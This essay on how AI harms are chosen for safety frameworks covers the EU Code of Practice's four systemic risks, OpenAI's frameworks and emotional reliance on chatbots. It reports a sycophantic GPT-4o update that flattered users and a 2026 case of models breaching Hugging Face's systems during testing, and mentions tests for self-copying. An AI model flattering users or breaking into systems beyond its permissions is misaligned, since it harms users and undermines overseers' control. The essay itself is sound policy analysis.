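It makes sense to choose the cheaper of two responses that work equally well. But if a developer subtracts the cost of testing from a harm's score, a dangerous harm can drop off the list because it is hard to study. It would be more transparent to rank the harms without considering cost, then publish which ones the developer can't afford to cover. Likewise, experts have a good reason to remove a response they judge impossible, but if they say that nobody can yet test for a harm, that is a reason to research it.

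There are only 2,024 ways to choose three harms from the 24 categories in the Delphi study, so a computer could score every list without a genetic algorithm.

Barnett and colleagues had to rank harms once, to pick the ten for their 2025 study. They used lay people's ratings from earlier work and gave a weight of 0.4 to severity and 0.2 each to plausibility, the number of people affected, and the effect on vulnerable groups. Lay people estimated the harms and researchers set the weights, which reversed the usual division of labour. One of the authors, an expert in policy and regulation, then considered which harms policymakers could do something about, and replaced three of the top ten with others from the top twenty. Lack of diversity, lack of fact-checking and overreliance on AI replaced changing job roles, clickbait and opinion monopolies. Barnett and colleagues published the weights, the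 swaps and the question the expert had asked, so a reader who disagrees can restore the original three.

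## The European Code of Practice: wide consultation and four mandatory risks

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models. The Act defines these risks in general terms but leaves the task of listing them to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives companies one way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on the drafts.

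The experts began with six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic and ended with four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. But each company initially judges whether those risks meet the Act's definition, and campaign groups dispute the experts' reading of it.

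### Who wrote the Code and who could comment

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. According to the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence (including a lack of financial interests), and sought a mix of genders and regions. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list of risks. The nine included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

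Everyone else could only comment. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also held working group meetings and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The survey form, reproduced in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), asked participants to rate each measure and said the Code would reflect their submissions "as far as possible".

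The consultation was wide, but it suited organised stakeholders better than ordinary people, and the Code's drafters did not convene a lay panel. Only participants and observers in the Code's plenary (its full assembly) could answer the surveys on the drafts, and they had two weeks to respond to the first one. A company's policy team can read a long legal draft in that time, but a teenager dependent on a chatbot would have needed a children's charity to speak for her.

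The chairs used their own judgment to weigh the comments instead of a rule for combining them. They warned in December 2024 that they had had little time since the first survey and might not have dealt with every point. Some comments clearly changed the text. Stakeholders said companies should keep records of serious incidents for longer than 12 months, so the chairs raised the period to 36 months in the third draft, and the final Code requires five years.

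Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. For the last round, the European Commission (2025) offered dedicated workshops to providers and to member states' representatives, and said the chairs planned to invite civil society groups and downstream industry (companies that build products on other companies' models) to additional ones. There was good reason to talk to providers, since they know what their tests can detect and would have to carry out whatever the chairs wrote. But the Code would also constrain them, and because it is voluntary, they could refuse to sign it, which gave them more leverage over the list than campaign groups had.

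That leverage is not evidence that providers got any particular risk removed. The chairs gave a legal reason for their biggest change, and that reason needs to be addressed regardless of who benefited from the change.

### From six risks to four

The table follows the list through the three drafts and the final text.

| Version | Risks that signatories had to treat as systemic | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
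| November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more, such as major accidents or privacy infringements |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories commit to "considering" additional risks, including privacy and sexual abuse images |
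| March 2025 | A "selected" list that no longer includes discrimination | An optional list, which includes discrimination and privacy |
| July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Signatories must look for further systemic risks of five types |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already separated required risks from voluntary ones, but the chairs seemed to expect the required list to grow. They asked participants which risks to prioritize "for addition to the main taxonomy", and how to handle AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

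The second draft made the division more formal by sorting risks into "selected" and "additional" tiers. The chairs moved automated AI research into the category for loss of human oversight instead of listing it separately. They also narrowed the manipulation risk. The first draft had included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", while the second focused on large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values.

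The chairs published the considerations behind their December list. Some came from the Act's definition, and others concerned how a harm unfolds, such as whether it is fast, irreversible or likely to set off further harms. The rest were practical: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether model providers could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how. A risk that nobody has studied would do badly on all three, as it would under OpenAI's requirement that a harm be measurable. The final Code leaves these practical considerations out of its description of what makes a risk systemic.

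Discrimination was still on the selected list in December. The chairs described it as a risk from model "propensities", meaning a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, but the Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities. In the third draft the chairs applied that part of the definition more strictly, so discrimination became optional.

### What the final Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) requires signatories to include the four "specified systemic risks" among those they assess, whatever the company thinks of them. Signatories must also follow a three-step process for finding more.

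1. The company compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". It has to consider five types of risk: to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on that list.
3. It identifies which of them are systemic risks that the model actually poses.

The examples for the first step are much broader than the four specified risks. They include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security, concentration of power, non-human welfare, and child sexual abuse material. A company has to at least consider these subjects.

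It can drop them at the third step, though. The Code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale as other companies build on the model. Other characteristics, such as speed, irreversibility and growth with a model's reach, only contribute to the case for calling a risk systemic. OpenAI's criteria for its Preparedness Framework require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so the Code is more open to slow harms in this respect.

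If a risk passes, the company must develop scenarios for it, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers of risk. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. This is sensible because a harm shouldn't be left out of the framework just because there is no good test for it.

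The final Code also mentions lay people directly. Companies gathering background information about a risk may use expert interviews or panels, and "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods". These are examples, as are web searches and literature reviews, and a company can choose other methods. "Frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" is one of eleven suggested ways to monitor a model after release. The Code therefore supports running a panel of chatbot users before compiling the list, but a company could probably comply without ever speaking to a user.

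The third step can determine whether a company assesses a risk such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Because public mental health is one of the Code's examples, a signatory ought to put dependence on its initial list. It must then ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. People formed intense attachments to chatbots that were much weaker than today's best models, which suggests that it isn't. But a more capable model may be better company, remember more and keep people talking for longer, in which case the risk grows with capability. A company that didn't want to assess dependence could conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities without obviously acting in bad faith.

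Even then, the company may have to deal with individual cases. Signatories must report serious incidents involving their models. The third draft referred only to serious harm to a person's health, but the final text specifies that this harm can be mental as well as physical. Signatories must also consider incidents when they list possible risks. A series of suicides linked to a chatbot could therefore force a company to reconsider dependence, although only after people had died.

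### The argument over "high-impact capabilities"

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

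The drafters read "specific" strictly. The chairs and vice-chairs called this requirement the core of the definition in a statement published with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to "risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities".

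The chairs were concerned partly about the number of companies involved. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models passed that threshold when the Act became law, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. The Code's heavy requirements, including outside evaluators, detailed reports and strong security, would be hard to justify for a model that can do nothing new.

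The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights campaign group, sets out the fullest objection in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the drafters had added a second test that the Act doesn't need. A model must first be advanced enough to count as posing systemic risk, and then each risk must come from whatever makes the model advanced. CDT would instead look at the scale of a model's impact. Many other products may rely on one advanced model, so an ordinary fault in it can spread much further than the same fault in a minor one.

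CDT also found support elsewhere in the Act. Recital 110, part of the introductory text explaining the Act's purpose, mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks. The duty to report serious incidents extends to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission may also write its own rules if technical standards don't deal with fundamental rights well enough. CDT thought it odd that neglecting these rights could be grounds for rejecting a standard but not the Code.

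These arguments show that the legislators cared about discrimination and had general-purpose models in mind, but not quite that discrimination is *specific* to high-impact capabilities. In EU law, a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, and the word "specific" would have little meaning if every fault in a popular model counted.

CDT's factual argument is better because CDT accepts the drafters' test and claims that discrimination meets it. CDT cites research that found larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understand the dialect better. If that holds more widely, some discrimination gets worse as models improve.

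The drafters needed some way to distinguish discrimination from manipulation, which they kept on the list, because weak models can produce propaganda too. The natural distinction is that more capable models are better at persuading people, whereas discrimination is a flaw that developers might expect to fade as models improve. The dialect research casts doubt on that expectation. One line of research on one dialect is thin support for a general rule, but it makes it unsafe to assume that discrimination never depends on capability.

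Capability could also matter because people rely more on capable models. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally biased against applicants with foreign names, but only the new one is reliable enough for thousands of employers to let it reject people without a human check. The new model's capabilities would then lead to large-scale harm. The December draft gave a similar example, the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions. Whether this makes the harm "specific" to those capabilities is open to interpretation.

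### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters' second reason for making these risks optional in March 2025, as quoted by CDT, was that the risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT examined the laws the drafters named and found a gap in each.

| Law | CDT's objection |
|---|---|
| Other parts of the AI Act | They mostly regulate finished systems, and a system built on an advanced model may not count as high-risk |
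| General Data Protection Regulation | Regulators judge case by case whether a model falls under it, and their advice on reducing the risk isn't binding |
| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | It applies to companies designated as "gatekeepers" and contains no assessment of risks to fundamental rights |

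The gap in the AI Act itself is probably the most serious. A small company might build a tool for screening job applications on top of a large developer's model. The company has to manage the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design, but if the model itself is biased, redesigning the tool may not help. CDT adds that the third draft didn't require the developer to tell the company what it had done to detect bias in its training data. The company would then be responsible for a fault it couldn't see or fix.

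The Code didn't necessarily have to fill the gap, since legislators can leave gaps in the law, on purpose or by mistake. But the drafters' argument has a similar weakness. Other laws already prohibit cyberattacks and biological weapons, and nobody proposed making those risks optional for that reason. Whether another law would address a risk better is a policy question and doesn't affect what "systemic risk" means.

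In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups objected that the third draft included fundamental rights only for information, which they said would make the Code a poor model for later standards. The Code may serve as a bridge until the EU adopts formal standards, and the people who write those standards may well start from its list of risks. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on the same draft, Hugging Face raised concerns about defining risks "outside of an established scientific consensus". Satisfying both would have been difficult, since the civil society groups wanted the drafters to make more kinds of risk mandatory, while Hugging Face wanted firmer evidence before they defined any.

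Some EU legislators had also raised "great concern" about the Code, according to a 25 March 2025 report by MLex, a regulatory news service, cited in the joint letter. Their complaint matters in a different way from a campaign group's because a legislature that defines a term has an interest in stopping those who apply it from redefining it.

The final text partly met these objections. It moved risks to fundamental rights from an optional list into a process that every signatory has to follow, and it included the environment, which CDT said the third draft had omitted altogether, as one of the examples. But the drafters kept the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which most of these risks may not meet, and made it an essential characteristic.

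### What the law means and who should choose

Two disagreements are mixed together here. One is about what the law means. Lawyers can argue about the word "specific", the Commission can issue guidance, and a court can make the final decision. A panel of a thousand Europeans, however well briefed, would have nothing useful to add on that question.

The other is about who should decide which harms deserve a framework's strongest protections. If the drafters read the Act correctly, legislators already excluded most discrimination when they adopted the definition, and anyone who objects should try to change the Act. If CDT is right, experts narrowed a choice that elected representatives had made. The remedy would then be to restore the legislators' choice, which more public consultation by the same experts wouldn't do.

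The AI Office had doubts about leaving the list of risks to the Code. In a note in the second draft, it pointed out that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign, and suggested that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines. That would at least have made a public authority answerable for the list. The Code instead gives part of the choice to 13 appointed experts and leaves the rest to each company, subject to the AI Office's checks.

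A company has the weakest claim of anyone involved to make the first judgment about fundamental rights, because it bears the burden of each risk it adds, while other people are harmed if it leaves one out. It does know its model best, which is a good reason to have it compile the evidence.

None of this shows whether the four risks are the right ones. They overlap well with the top five in the Delphi study's severity ranking, which included dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. They leave out two others from that top five, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, which a single company's tests could do little about. They match public concern less well. In the 2024 Pew surveys, the public and the experts were both most worried about impersonation, misuse of personal information and inaccurate information, none of which is listed separately among the four.

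### What OpenAI did with the list

On 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing the Code, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Signatories then had to write or adapt their frameworks, so their frameworks can show whether the duty to look beyond the four risks has had any effect.

It doesn't appear to have changed the list in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of the framework that OpenAI adopted under the Code. OpenAI covers the same four risks and no others. Its definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risks follow the Code's almost word for word. For loss of control, it adds language about autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, taken from California's law.

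OpenAI wrote one document to satisfy both California and the EU, and this may have narrowed its view of risk. Its definition of systemic risk doesn't mention fundamental rights. The definition gives California's figures for deaths and losses in a single incident only as examples of severe harm, so other kinds of harm could also qualify. But those figures come from a law about catastrophes, and a model that treats millions of job applicants slightly unfairly will never cause a single incident of that kind.

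OpenAI defines manipulation more narrowly than the Code does. Samwald and colleagues included the distortion of people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and emphasised persuasion over several turns of a conversation, where people may not notice the influence. OpenAI refers only to behaviour, and its examples are all coordinated campaigns. It leaves out persuasion between one user and a chatbot, which is the part of manipulation closest to emotional dependence.

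OpenAI's approach also seems hard to reconcile with the Code's rules for the four specified risks. The Code requires measurable tiers for each of them and allows other criteria only for risks outside the list. OpenAI still has no measurable tiers for manipulation. The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk they identify, and OpenAI says it currently does this for the other three.

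OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release is reasonable. A laboratory test can show that a model writes persuasive messages, but an influence operation also needs fake accounts, an audience and a plan, and a company is more likely to detect those by monitoring how people use the model. The Code's preamble encourages alternative methods if a company can show that their results are at least as good. The full framework, which OpenAI has to give the AI Office without redactions, may contain more than the public summary. Judging by the summary alone, though, OpenAI doesn't yet treat manipulation, one of the four mandatory risks, as the Code prescribes.

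OpenAI says it consults much the same specialists, industry bodies and officials to identify risks as it does under its Preparedness Framework, with the European Commission as the main addition. It also says it "may" seek input from outside experts "and other stakeholders" when it assesses risks and safeguards, but doesn't say who those stakeholders are. After a possible incident, users can report it through support tickets and forms. OpenAI mentions no lay panel, survey or community consultation.

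OpenAI's rules for changing its framework make it unlikely that the company will broaden its list of risks on its own. Senior staff and the Safety Advisory Group can propose updates, but the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Lawyers are well placed to decide what the Code requires, but they have less reason to ask what users would want the company to guard against. Any important change then goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, taking account of changes in law, new capabilities, incidents and industry practice.

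### Other signatories and the Commission's role

Google DeepMind published its September 2025 framework two months after Google committed to signing the Code. The framework lists AI research separately, but the Code includes self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models under loss of control, so the framework covers much the same risks as the Code and adds none.

Two companies are a small sample, and both had covered most of these risks before the Code existed. Still, the result is to be expected, because each extra risk means more scenarios, tests and reports, and gives the company another possible reason to hold back a product. Companies can use the strict reading of "specific" as a respectable argument against adding risks.

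Readers of a public framework also can't tell whether a company considered other risks and rejected them for good reasons. That information belongs in the Model Report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office before it puts a model on the market and which must describe how the company looked for risks of all five types. Companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A campaign group that suspects a company of dismissing discrimination too quickly may therefore never see the company's reasoning. Independent evaluators won't necessarily expose the omission either, because under the Code they are meant to test the model for the risks the company identified.

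This makes the AI Office the main check on the companies' choices. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's duties for these models began in August 2026, and the Office can use the reports to ask why a company left a risk out. To do this well, the Office needs people who understand both the models and the harms. The chairs recommended that its AI safety unit grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier developments and considering what they meant for its work.

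The AI Office can also tell companies about risks directly. When signatories compile their initial lists, they must consider relevant information from the Office and from the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise on the Act. If the Office ran its own panel of affected people and sent companies the results, signatories would have to consider those too. Lay people could then contribute to the process without a change to the Code, though each company would still apply the "specific" test to the risks they reported.

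Changing the four specified risks would be harder. The chairs suggested a review about every two years, with input from stakeholders and independent experts, and emergency updates in rare cases. But companies would need to sign any update, according to the third draft. If a future review restored discrimination to the mandatory list, a company that objected could decline to sign the new version. It would still have to obey the Act, but the meaning of "specific" in the Act would remain open until the Commission or a court settled it.

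## What each approach misses and costs

One way to compare expert rankings with panels is to check who foresaw harms that have since occurred. Two candidates are dependence on chatbots and AI agents that break into computer systems without permission. The public put overreliance at the top of the 2023 ranking, and specialists had cyberattacks and autonomous models on their lists by the end of that year. However, the record does not divide neatly into one harm that each group foresaw and the other missed.

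### Two kinds of reliance

"Overreliance" can mean relying too much on a chatbot for information or relying on it too much emotionally. Someone might take the wrong dose of a medicine because the chatbot recommended it, or stop seeing friends because the chatbot is easier to talk to. Making the chatbot more accurate helps with the first problem but does little about the second.

OpenAI had described reliance on information before anyone polled the public about it. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report from March 2023, defined overreliance as trusting and depending on a model so much that mistakes go unnoticed. OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models improved, because users would find errors harder to spot and would check less often. It also suspected that GPT-4's cautious phrasing made the problem worse by leading people to trust the model more. Many of OpenAI's remedies depended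 on the companies building products on GPT-4. It urged them to document the model's limits, avoid implying that it was human, and consider how changes to the model's tone or personality might affect users.

The June 2023 ranking therefore confirmed a concern that OpenAI had already published. The Collective Intelligence Project used participants' comments to define overreliance as less human engagement in decisions, uncritical acceptance of a model's answers, and neglect of other sources, all of which concern information. The organisers proposed matching tests, such as comparing how often people believe a false claim when it comes from a model and when it comes from a person. Their appendix also suggested studying users' emotional wellbeing, but under a category that ranked eleventh out of 15. The statement about attachment to chatbots had finished in the bottom five.

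OpenAI replied to the ranking in two paragraphs, saying it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the roundtable. It pointed to the section on overreliance in its system card, agreed that the problem needed "more thorough evaluation", and mentioned its work on AI literacy and its grants to ten teams experimenting with public input. It didn't name a test, a deadline or anyone responsible, so outsiders had no way to tell whether it had followed through.

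### How emotional reliance became something to test

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, an August 2024 safety report on a model that could hold spoken conversations, discusses emotional reliance. It describes testers who talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign. It thought companionship might help lonely people but could also affect healthy relationships, and it promised to investigate. However, it discussed the subject under "societal impacts", separately from the risks it scored under the Preparedness Framework. Persuasion, which was still a tracked category, was scored "medium".

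In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and MIT ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and followed 981 people in a 28-day randomised trial. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways. The heaviest users, roughly the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt that they socialised less. The trial randomised the model and the instructions people received, but not how much they used ChatGPT, so this doesn't show that heavy use makes people dependent. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more.

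In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its pre-release checks. It also reported that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

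That episode weakens the case for simply listening to users more, but a panel differs from a thumbs-up button. The button records what someone enjoys at that moment, whereas a panel can ask what they would want after thinking about it. People can enjoy flattery and still vote for a rule against it. The episode doesn't strengthen the case for expert rankings either, since the testers noticed the problem by spending time with the model, and OpenAI had no specific test for it.

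After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI claimed progress on avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. But its *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the places where its safeguards needed to be stronger, and those are probably the conversations that matter most for dependence.

On 27 October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users early that year, according to Phang and colleagues, so that would be at least 600,000 people. (OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially.)

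OpenAI's new test for emotional reliance checks whether the model produces content that breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment, according to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. A chatbot could pass every time even if a user had no other company. OpenAI also did not make emotional reliance a tracked category, so the Preparedness Framework's thresholds and reports don't apply to it.

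### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In November, Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* reported seven more lawsuits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said OpenAI had designed GPT-4o "to emotionally entangle users". The mother of a 40-year-old Colorado man later claimed that the company's design choices foster "unhealthy dependencies", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

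IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more cases from October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two from people who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes some of them. It has denied causing Raine's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common the harm is. Two legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, brought all seven of the November 2025 cases, and one or both were involved in each of the October 2026 cases. Lawsuits may have increased partly because lawyers have become better at finding clients.

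Most of these plaintiffs describe emotional reliance or delusions, which is not what the 2023 participants had in mind. Hindustan Times also mentions a closer match, in which parents allege that their daughter died after ChatGPT advised her to reduce her epilepsy medication. If the allegation is true, she relied on a chatbot for information that was wrong.

### Did the ranking lead to the test?

There is no good evidence that the ranking influenced OpenAI. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI credits more than 170 clinicians and its own earlier research. It mentions neither the ranking nor the lawsuits, though a company in litigation has an obvious reason to leave lawsuits out. A developer that followed the ranking closely would also have tested for misplaced trust first, because participants cared much less about attachment.

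One person, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, contributed to both projects. The Collective Intelligence Project thanked her for her help with the 2023 ranking, and she is an author of the 2025 study of emotional well-being. She may have carried ideas from one to the other, but the study's introduction describes it as a response to academic research on how people bond with chatbots, and does not mention the ranking.

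OpenAI had its own data on heavy users by the spring of 2025, released a failed update in April, and faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death in August, before it announced the test in October. Any of these probably influenced the test more than a two-year-old survey about something slightly different.

The panel therefore deserves less credit for identifying this harm than its top-ranked statement suggests. The specialists don't deserve much credit either. OpenAI's staff had described both kinds of reliance by August 2024, but no rule required the company to act on that warning, and it took another 14 months to make emotional reliance part of its standard tests.

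### AI agents and unauthorised cyberattacks

Specialists anticipated this harm. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and the group found it ineffective at doing so. By December 2023 OpenAI was tracking cybersecurity and model autonomy.

In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

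Listing the risk had not led to adequate safeguards. Constantin reported that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model involved. This may be partly because the company's framework required safeguards during development only for a model at the Critical threshold, and the break-in happened during testing. OpenAI had also moved most of the old autonomy category to its research list in 2025.

The specialists' picture of the harm also mattered, because a framework can name the right harm and still guard against the wrong form of it. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, the cybersecurity section is mostly about people using the model to attack others, and the main remedies are training it to refuse malicious requests and monitoring for misuse. Refusals offer less protection when the company itself reduces them, as it had done for the 2026 test.

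Having the risk on the list helped once the evidence arrived, because OpenAI could compare Astra, its upcoming model, with a threshold it had already written. Axios reported that the company paused deployment-focused training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and kept many research projects paused until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the break-in and the evidence about Astra had "added urgency" to its work on monitoring and containment. The testers who doubted the April 2025 update had no such threshold to cite, and OpenAI admitted that its reviews of general model behaviour had been less formal than its reviews of tracked risks.

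A panel might have named this harm just as well. Misuse, which included hacking, was the highest-ranked type of harm in the 2023 ranking. Oversight, the top category overall, covered whether people monitor AI systems, which is what went wrong here. But that category was too general to be much of a forecast, because it doesn't tell an engineer which test environment to watch.

### Why these two cases can't settle the matter

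Choosing cases after the fact favours any method that has had a success. In an invented example, specialists list 20 harms and a panel lists five. Twelve harms occur over the next five years, of which ten were on the specialists' list and four were on the panel's. The specialists predicted 83% of the harms that occurred, and 50% of their warnings came true. The panel predicted 33%, and 80% of its warnings came true. Someone who compared one success from each list would conclude that the lists did equally well. Which list is better depends on whether missing a harm is worse than preparing for one that never occurs.

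The score also depends on how loosely one reads the predictions. The 2023 participants look prescient if "overreliance" includes falling in love with a chatbot, but only partly right if it means trusting wrong answers. A pool of 136 statements will contain something that resembles almost any later harm.

When a warning helps prevent a harm, there may also be little evidence that the warning was right. If safeguards against biological weapons work, nobody dies, and the specialists who asked for them seem to have exaggerated. OpenAI's earlier cyber safeguards may likewise have stopped attacks that nobody heard about. Slow harms, by contrast, may happen without being recorded, since a gradual loss of skill may never appear in a lawsuit or a company announcement.

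To test fairly which group foresees harms better, researchers would have to ask both for probabilities of the same precisely worded harms, wait several years, and have judges who don't know who predicted what decide which harms occurred. The test wouldn't show which group has the better claim to decide how much each harm matters.

### A longer list or deeper tests

Testing for even one harm can take a lot of work. METR, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-4o for dangerous autonomy with 86 tasks, and more than 3,800 people took part in OpenAI's study of how persuasive the model's voice was. Clinicians reviewed over 1,800 model answers for emotional reliance and other mental health risks. A developer that tried to test this much for all 24 risks in the Delphi study would probably test for most of them badly.

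A short list of harms leaves gaps that testing those harms more deeply won't close. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o generally did well on the company's tests because none of them specifically measured sycophancy, and adding more virology questions would not have helped.

OpenAI has in effect settled on two levels. A few harms get the full procedure of thresholds and safeguards, while others, now including emotional reliance, get a standard test before release. This seems a reasonable way to cover more harms without spreading specialists too thinly. The danger is that the company stops looking for a harm once a model passes a basic test. A long list of weak tests would protect few people, though it would look impressive in a safety report. Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council called evaluations that nobody has validated or audited "just a marketing stunt" at a Harvard discussion reported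 in *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026).

### Harms that resist measurement

OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it removed persuasion from its framework, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Its own earlier work shows that persuasion can be measured. In the *GPT-4o System Card*, AI conversations shifted people's opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human, and a week later the effect had shrunk to 0.8%. But these figures describe changes in hypothetical party preferences and don't show what happens when millions of people talk to the same persuasive chatbot for a year before an election.

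Emotional reliance raises a similar problem, which is worse because unhealthy attachment is rare. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the people with an unhealthy attachment and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). If 0.15% of users have such an attachment, then among 100,000 users it correctly flags 135 people and wrongly flags about 1,000. Only about 12% of the people it flags have an unhealthy attachment. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its estimates to medical tests for rare diseases.

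A representative panel can also miss rare harms. At a rate of 0.15%, a panel of 1,000 people would include only one or two with a heightened attachment to ChatGPT, even if every member used it weekly. Their votes would barely affect the average. Phang and colleagues conclude from their own data that researchers should focus on specific groups of users as well as on totals. For a panel, that means deliberately recruiting heavy users, so the sample would no longer represent the country.

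Neither approach solves the problem of diffuse harms. Specialists tend to assess something they can count, such as whether a model's reply follows the rules, instead of the harm itself. A general panel can discuss the harm but may include almost nobody who has experienced it.

### Time and money

The two main exercises took different amounts of time.

| | 2023 public ranking | 2026 Delphi study |
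|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 Americans | 272 specialists from 37 countries |
| Collecting answers | Two weeks in June 2023 | Three rounds, September to November 2025 |
| Report | October 2023 | 2026 |
| Main result | Scores for 136 short statements | Probabilities of five levels of harm for 24 risks |

The public ranking was faster partly because participants only had to choose between pairs of statements, with no briefing and no request to reconsider. Panels that give people time to learn are slower. The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI took eight days of meetings for just 40 people, and the radiotherapy study lasted a year. An expert survey can also be quick if the organisers run only one round.

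Experts' time presumably costs more per hour, but a stakeholder panel needs recruitment, briefing materials and often someone to run the discussions. Consulting either group probably costs little compared with building tests and safeguards for the harms the developer chooses.

Delay is a weak objection to panels in most cases. OpenAI took 16 months to go from the first version of its Preparedness Framework to the second, long enough to run the whole 2023 ranking, from survey to report, several times. The objection is stronger in emergencies. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra did. No panel could have learned enough to help in two weeks, and the question was technical anyway.

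### Openness and secrecy

A panel works best when everyone can see the evidence it considered. The Collective Intelligence Project published its statements and a transcript of the roundtable, so outsiders can check how it reached its conclusions. A developer can't safely publish evidence such as a working method for attacking a hospital's computers.

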